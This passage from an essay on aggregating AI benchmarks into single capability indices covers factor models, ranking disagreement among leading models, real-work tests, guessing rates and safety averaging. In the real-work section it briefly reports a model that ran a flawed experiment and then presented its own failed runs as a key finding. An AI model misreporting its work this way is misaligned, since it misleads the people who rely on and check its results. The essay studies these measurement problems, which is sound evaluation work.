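(1 + (p − 1)r) / p

When one component explains 90% of the variance in scores across five benchmarks, the average correlation between the benchmarks is about 0.88. The component studies therefore confirm that scores rise together, but they provide little evidence of a single ability beyond what the correlations already provide.

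Principal components also have no place for a benchmark's own errors. Kearns points out that they treat all variation as common, so a fault such as an unusual answer format leaks into the capability estimates. Factor analysis gives each benchmark j an error of its own:

scoreⱼ = λⱼg + eⱼ

Here g is the common factor, λⱼ is the benchmark's loading on it, and eⱼ is the part of the score specific to that benchmark. If the scores and g have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72, and the factor accounts for 81% of the variation on the first benchmark and 64% on the second. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used this method on Artificial Analysis' data for 156 models and ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every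 loading was above 0.76. The common factor also includes any error that affects several benchmarks at once.

*One Capability or Many?* also tested how many factors to keep by comparing each component with what random data of the same size would produce. On a scale where each benchmark contributes 1 to a total of about 12, the first component measured 9.53, far above its cut-off of 1.79. The second measured 0.91, below its cut-off of 1.57, so the test kept one factor. But the first component left only about 2.5 for all the others combined. The second accounted for more than a third of that and would have needed almost two thirds to pass. The test can easily miss a second factor when the first is this large.

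### Agreement across years and disagreement at the top

Models released years apart differ on almost any task. Epoch AI notes that this helps explain high correlations even between benchmarks on which current models differ, such as METR's time horizons and FrontierMath.

As an invented example of how large the effect can be, suppose a model's score on each benchmark is its general level plus an independent, benchmark-specific part with a standard deviation of 8 points. General levels vary widely among all models of the past few years but very little among the current leaders.

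| | All models | Current leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of general level | 20 points | 3 points |
| Correlation between two benchmarks | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Pairs of models that the two benchmarks rank in opposite orders | 17% | 46% |

Both columns use the same benchmarks. These agree well when separating 2023 models from 2026 models, but two benchmarks rank a pair of current leaders in opposite orders almost half the time. This is consistent with Sha and Zhao's finding that the Open LLM Leaderboard had a higher effective dimensionality among its strongest models than across the whole list.

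Epoch's index shows the same thing for frontier models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. A company that chose a programming model by overall score would have picked the weaker of the two at software engineering. By October 23, refitting the index had raised Fable 5.1's overall score to 166, a change as large as the original gap between the two models.

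Some of this disagreement depends on which company developed the model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* removes the dominant dimension from the scores and calls what remains "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. Ho and colleagues' fitted scale was also inaccurate for Claude models on some benchmarks.

Low correlations between benchmarks need as much care as high ones, because they may be based on only a few models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, and suggests that writing code and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. But the paper accepted pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. With five models, the 95% interval around 0.04 runs from about −0.87 to 0.89, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or strongly positive.

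### Six accounts of one leaderboard

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues tested their six possible structures for the second Open LLM Leaderboard against the models' answers to individual items. The table shows how badly each structure reproduced the correlations between items and how well it predicted results left out of the fit. For prediction, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

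| Structure | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability that acts through six specific ones | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus six unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general ability plus six correlated specific ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

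A structure with six unrelated abilities predicts individual answers well but can't explain why a model that is good at one benchmark tends to be good at the others. A structure with one general ability explains that but predicts less accurately. Hardy and colleagues prefer the fifth structure, which psychologists call a bifactor model. The sixth fits the correlations slightly better but predicts much worse, which suggests that it fitted quirks of the sample.

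The specific abilities don't correspond neatly to the benchmarks' names. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled items between benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well. All six structures also underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks were related. The evidence for a general factor is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular set of specific abilities.

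Under the bifactor model, the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−(ag + cs − b)))

where g is the model's general ability, s is its specific ability on that benchmark, b is the item's difficulty, and a and c are the item's sensitivities to the two abilities. Hardy and colleagues prove that two models can have equal scores on every benchmark and still have different abilities.

Suppose a, c and b all equal 1 for every item. Model J has a general ability of 2 and no specific strengths. Model K has a general ability of 1 and a specific strength of 1 on each of the six benchmarks. Both have a 73% chance of answering any item on these benchmarks correctly, so no average, ranking rule or choice of weights can separate them. On a seventh benchmark, where neither has a specific strength, J still has a 73% chance on each item, but K has only 50%. K could easily be a model that its developer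 trained for each of the six benchmarks. An evaluator who fits this structure to the six benchmarks will probably give both models a general ability close to 2, because one shared strength looks more likely than six separate ones.

Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models by estimated general ability instead of average score. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 43 models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. This is good evidence that a place at the very top of that leaderboard reflects more than general ability. Whether the new leaders are better models is less certain, because the estimates of general ability also contain errors and many of the leaders had nearly identical scores.

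The general factor also correlates closely with model size, which supports Kearns' suspicion that it is often a proxy for the number of parameters. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about 1.05 units higher on the general factor. The effect of size was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six specific abilities, and 0.52 for the sixth, MMLU-Pro, perhaps because larger models can store more facts.

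Models with a chat template, the format developers use to train models on instructions, scored 1.82 units higher on the ability specific to IFEval, which tests instruction following, but 1.03 units lower on the ability specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories. These differences partly cancel in an average. Hardy and colleagues suggest there may be a trade-off between following instructions and flexible reasoning, but they compared existing models rather than training the same model in two ways, and the MuSR estimate was much less reliable than the IFEval one.

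### Adding people to the scale

A single scale works worst when the test-takers include people. Most people solve the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI almost perfectly but do little better than chance on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA. Many language models show the opposite pattern. On Epoch's scale, the test-taker with the higher capability has the higher expected score on every benchmark, so the scale cannot represent people being ahead on the puzzles and models being ahead on the science questions.

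A 2026 extension of the index gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and the expected score depends on the weighted sum of the abilities minus the benchmark's difficulty. A strong ability can therefore make up for a weak one, as in an average. The four fitted abilities correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks with tools, and older question-answering tests. The leading models ranked above every group of people, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but below the experts on abstract puzzles. The four-ability version also predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did.

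However, it is not established that there are four abilities. The table of scores was only 6% full, with about six scores per test-taker, and repeated fits at first produced different sets of abilities. The fits agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four out of ten fits placed the human groups differently. The fourth ability mostly reflects when the tests were run, because nobody has given the benchmarks that define it to recent models. In a separate data set, Zhu also found the scores too sparse to show whether capability has one dimension or several.

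### The same order at different distances

Zhu studied how fast the price of AI services falls for a given level of capability by relating models' posted prices to their positions on a fitted capability scale. Unusually, the result depends on the distances between models on that scale as well as their order.

Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check behaved differently for models from different years, which can be a sign of contamination. When Zhu refitted the scale without those six, the order of 496 models hardly changed, with a Spearman correlation of 0.998 between the old and new scales. But the estimated yearly fall in prices, calculated using only the best estimate of each model's capability, went from 59% to 32%. Removing the six benchmarks had halved the price difference associated with one unit of capability. Under Zhu's preregistered method, which allows more for error in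 the capability estimates, the rate fell only from 40% to 29%, and chance could explain the change.

Zhu concludes that agreement on rankings "does not license claims about levels or increments". The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar point about Epoch's index by comparing it to IQ, where the distances between scores also come from the method's assumptions. Epoch AI also compares its index to IQ tests. The essay adds that the index estimates a tendency to score highly on benchmarks, which is related to capability but not the same thing.

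### Combined scores and real work

If the common factor is worth measuring, it should predict something outside the benchmarks. Zhu's scale had a correlation of 0.88 with release date and agreed with LMArena's ranking at 0.70, but Zhu admits that almost any competent measure would pass these checks. For five benchmarks with records of individual answers, Zhu also estimated the models' abilities from each benchmark alone. These estimates had a median correlation of 0.73 with the overall scale, but the correlation for chess puzzles was 0.10.

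Epoch AI has run a harder check, giving models tasks that its own staff do, such as planning research and designing charts, and grading the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, which had 11 tasks and six models. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the grading criteria on average. They also scored close together on the index, so the combined score was a fair guide to how they compared on the October tasks.

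*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models that topped the index in November. They were roughly level on the index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the paper's 11 tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. With so few tasks, luck may account for some of the 17-point gap. If the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. Luck alone would then seldom produce a gap this wide, though the true difference could be much smaller than 17 points.

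The average grade also hides the fact that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, so 65% does not mean that a model can do 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues explain that a model may satisfy the easy criteria and fail the one that matters. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone has to catch a mistake like that, and doing so takes much of the time the model was supposed to save.

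The Remote Labor Index gives no partial credit. It consists of real freelance projects, and a model succeeds only if human judges find its work at least as good as a professional's. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. By November, Anthropic was reporting 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 and Astra had also tied for first place on Epoch's benchmark index in October.

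Different tests of real work also have different leaders. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields that they consider the most valuable for advanced models, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Epoch's staff and a chip designer could reasonably choose different models. They can use a combined score to decide which models to try, but they have to run their own tasks to find out which of the top models is better.

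### Guessing

Some failures matter more to users than their weight in an index suggests. AA-Omniscience, the factual test in the Artificial Analysis index, records whether a model that can't answer a question correctly declines to answer or gives a wrong answer as if it were right. Artificial Analysis published these rates of wrong answers in October and November 2026.

| Model | Share of missed questions on which it guessed |
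|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the remaining 40, one guesses 59% of the time, giving about 24 wrong answers, and the other guesses 4% of the time, giving one or two. They have the same accuracy, but a user who can't check the answers would much prefer the second.

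If the index's 5% component for abstaining is 100% minus the guessing rate, GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate of 59% lowers its score by about 2.4 points relative to Gemini 4 Carbon, whose rate is 11%. Astra still ranked ahead of Carbon in November. A hospital or a law firm might reasonably rule out a model that guesses so often, however well it does on everything else.

### Safety decisions

An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. That is usually acceptable to a buyer who wants an all-round assistant, but it can be dangerous in a safety evaluation. Suppose model X refuses harmful requests 99% of the time on nine safety tests and 60% of the time on a tenth, which covers dangerous pathogens. Model Y scores 94% on all ten. X has the higher average, 95.1% to 94%. Even the geometric mean, which penalises weak results, puts X slightly ahead. A rule that requires at least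 90% on every test rejects X and accepts Y, and it is simpler than changing the weights.

Rare failures are hard to measure even with a single test. A model that refuses all of 1,000 harmful requests has a perfect score, but the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, it could comply with about 3,000 of a million such requests. Averaging the perfect score with nine others hides both the number of trials and the harm that one failure could do. Each severe risk therefore needs its own result, reported with the worst case and the number of trials.

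A low combined score does not mean a model is safe, because an index can underrate specialised models. A model built for biology could score well below a general threshold and still help someone do serious harm. Evaluators who care about a particular danger need a scale for that danger. Epoch AI has one for cybersecurity, and found in October that the best open-weight model scored about the same on it as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier.

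Combined scores can also make a safety benchmark look more informative than it is. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability. If a safety benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with the general factor, that factor accounts for 81% of the variation in its scores. A developer could then release a larger model and present its higher score as progress in safety. Such a benchmark can still be useful, because a more capable model may understand better what it should refuse. But it adds little to what a capability score already shows, and a safety average made of such benchmarks adds little more.

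*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit modelled most closely on *Safetywashing*, used Epoch's index to measure how far the language models tested in academic papers were behind the best one available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 746 papers that gave a date for their tests and used a model with an index score, it was only 3.52 points, so estimated dates may account for much of the larger figure. About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A single score suits this purpose well, because the models are often far apart and the only question is how outdated they are. The lag also matters for safety, since a finding that an old, small model can't do something dangerous is poor evidence about current ones.

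Developers also use fitted scales to track how fast their own models are improving. Anthropic used its own version of Epoch's index to assess Claude Mythos Preview. That version includes internal benchmarks, which are less likely to have leaked and can stay difficult after the public ones saturate. But a rate of progress depends on the distances between models, and in Zhu's study those distances were sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Before a company relies on such a trend to decide whether progress has sped up, it should refit the scale without the benchmarks it trusts least and check whether the slope stays similar.
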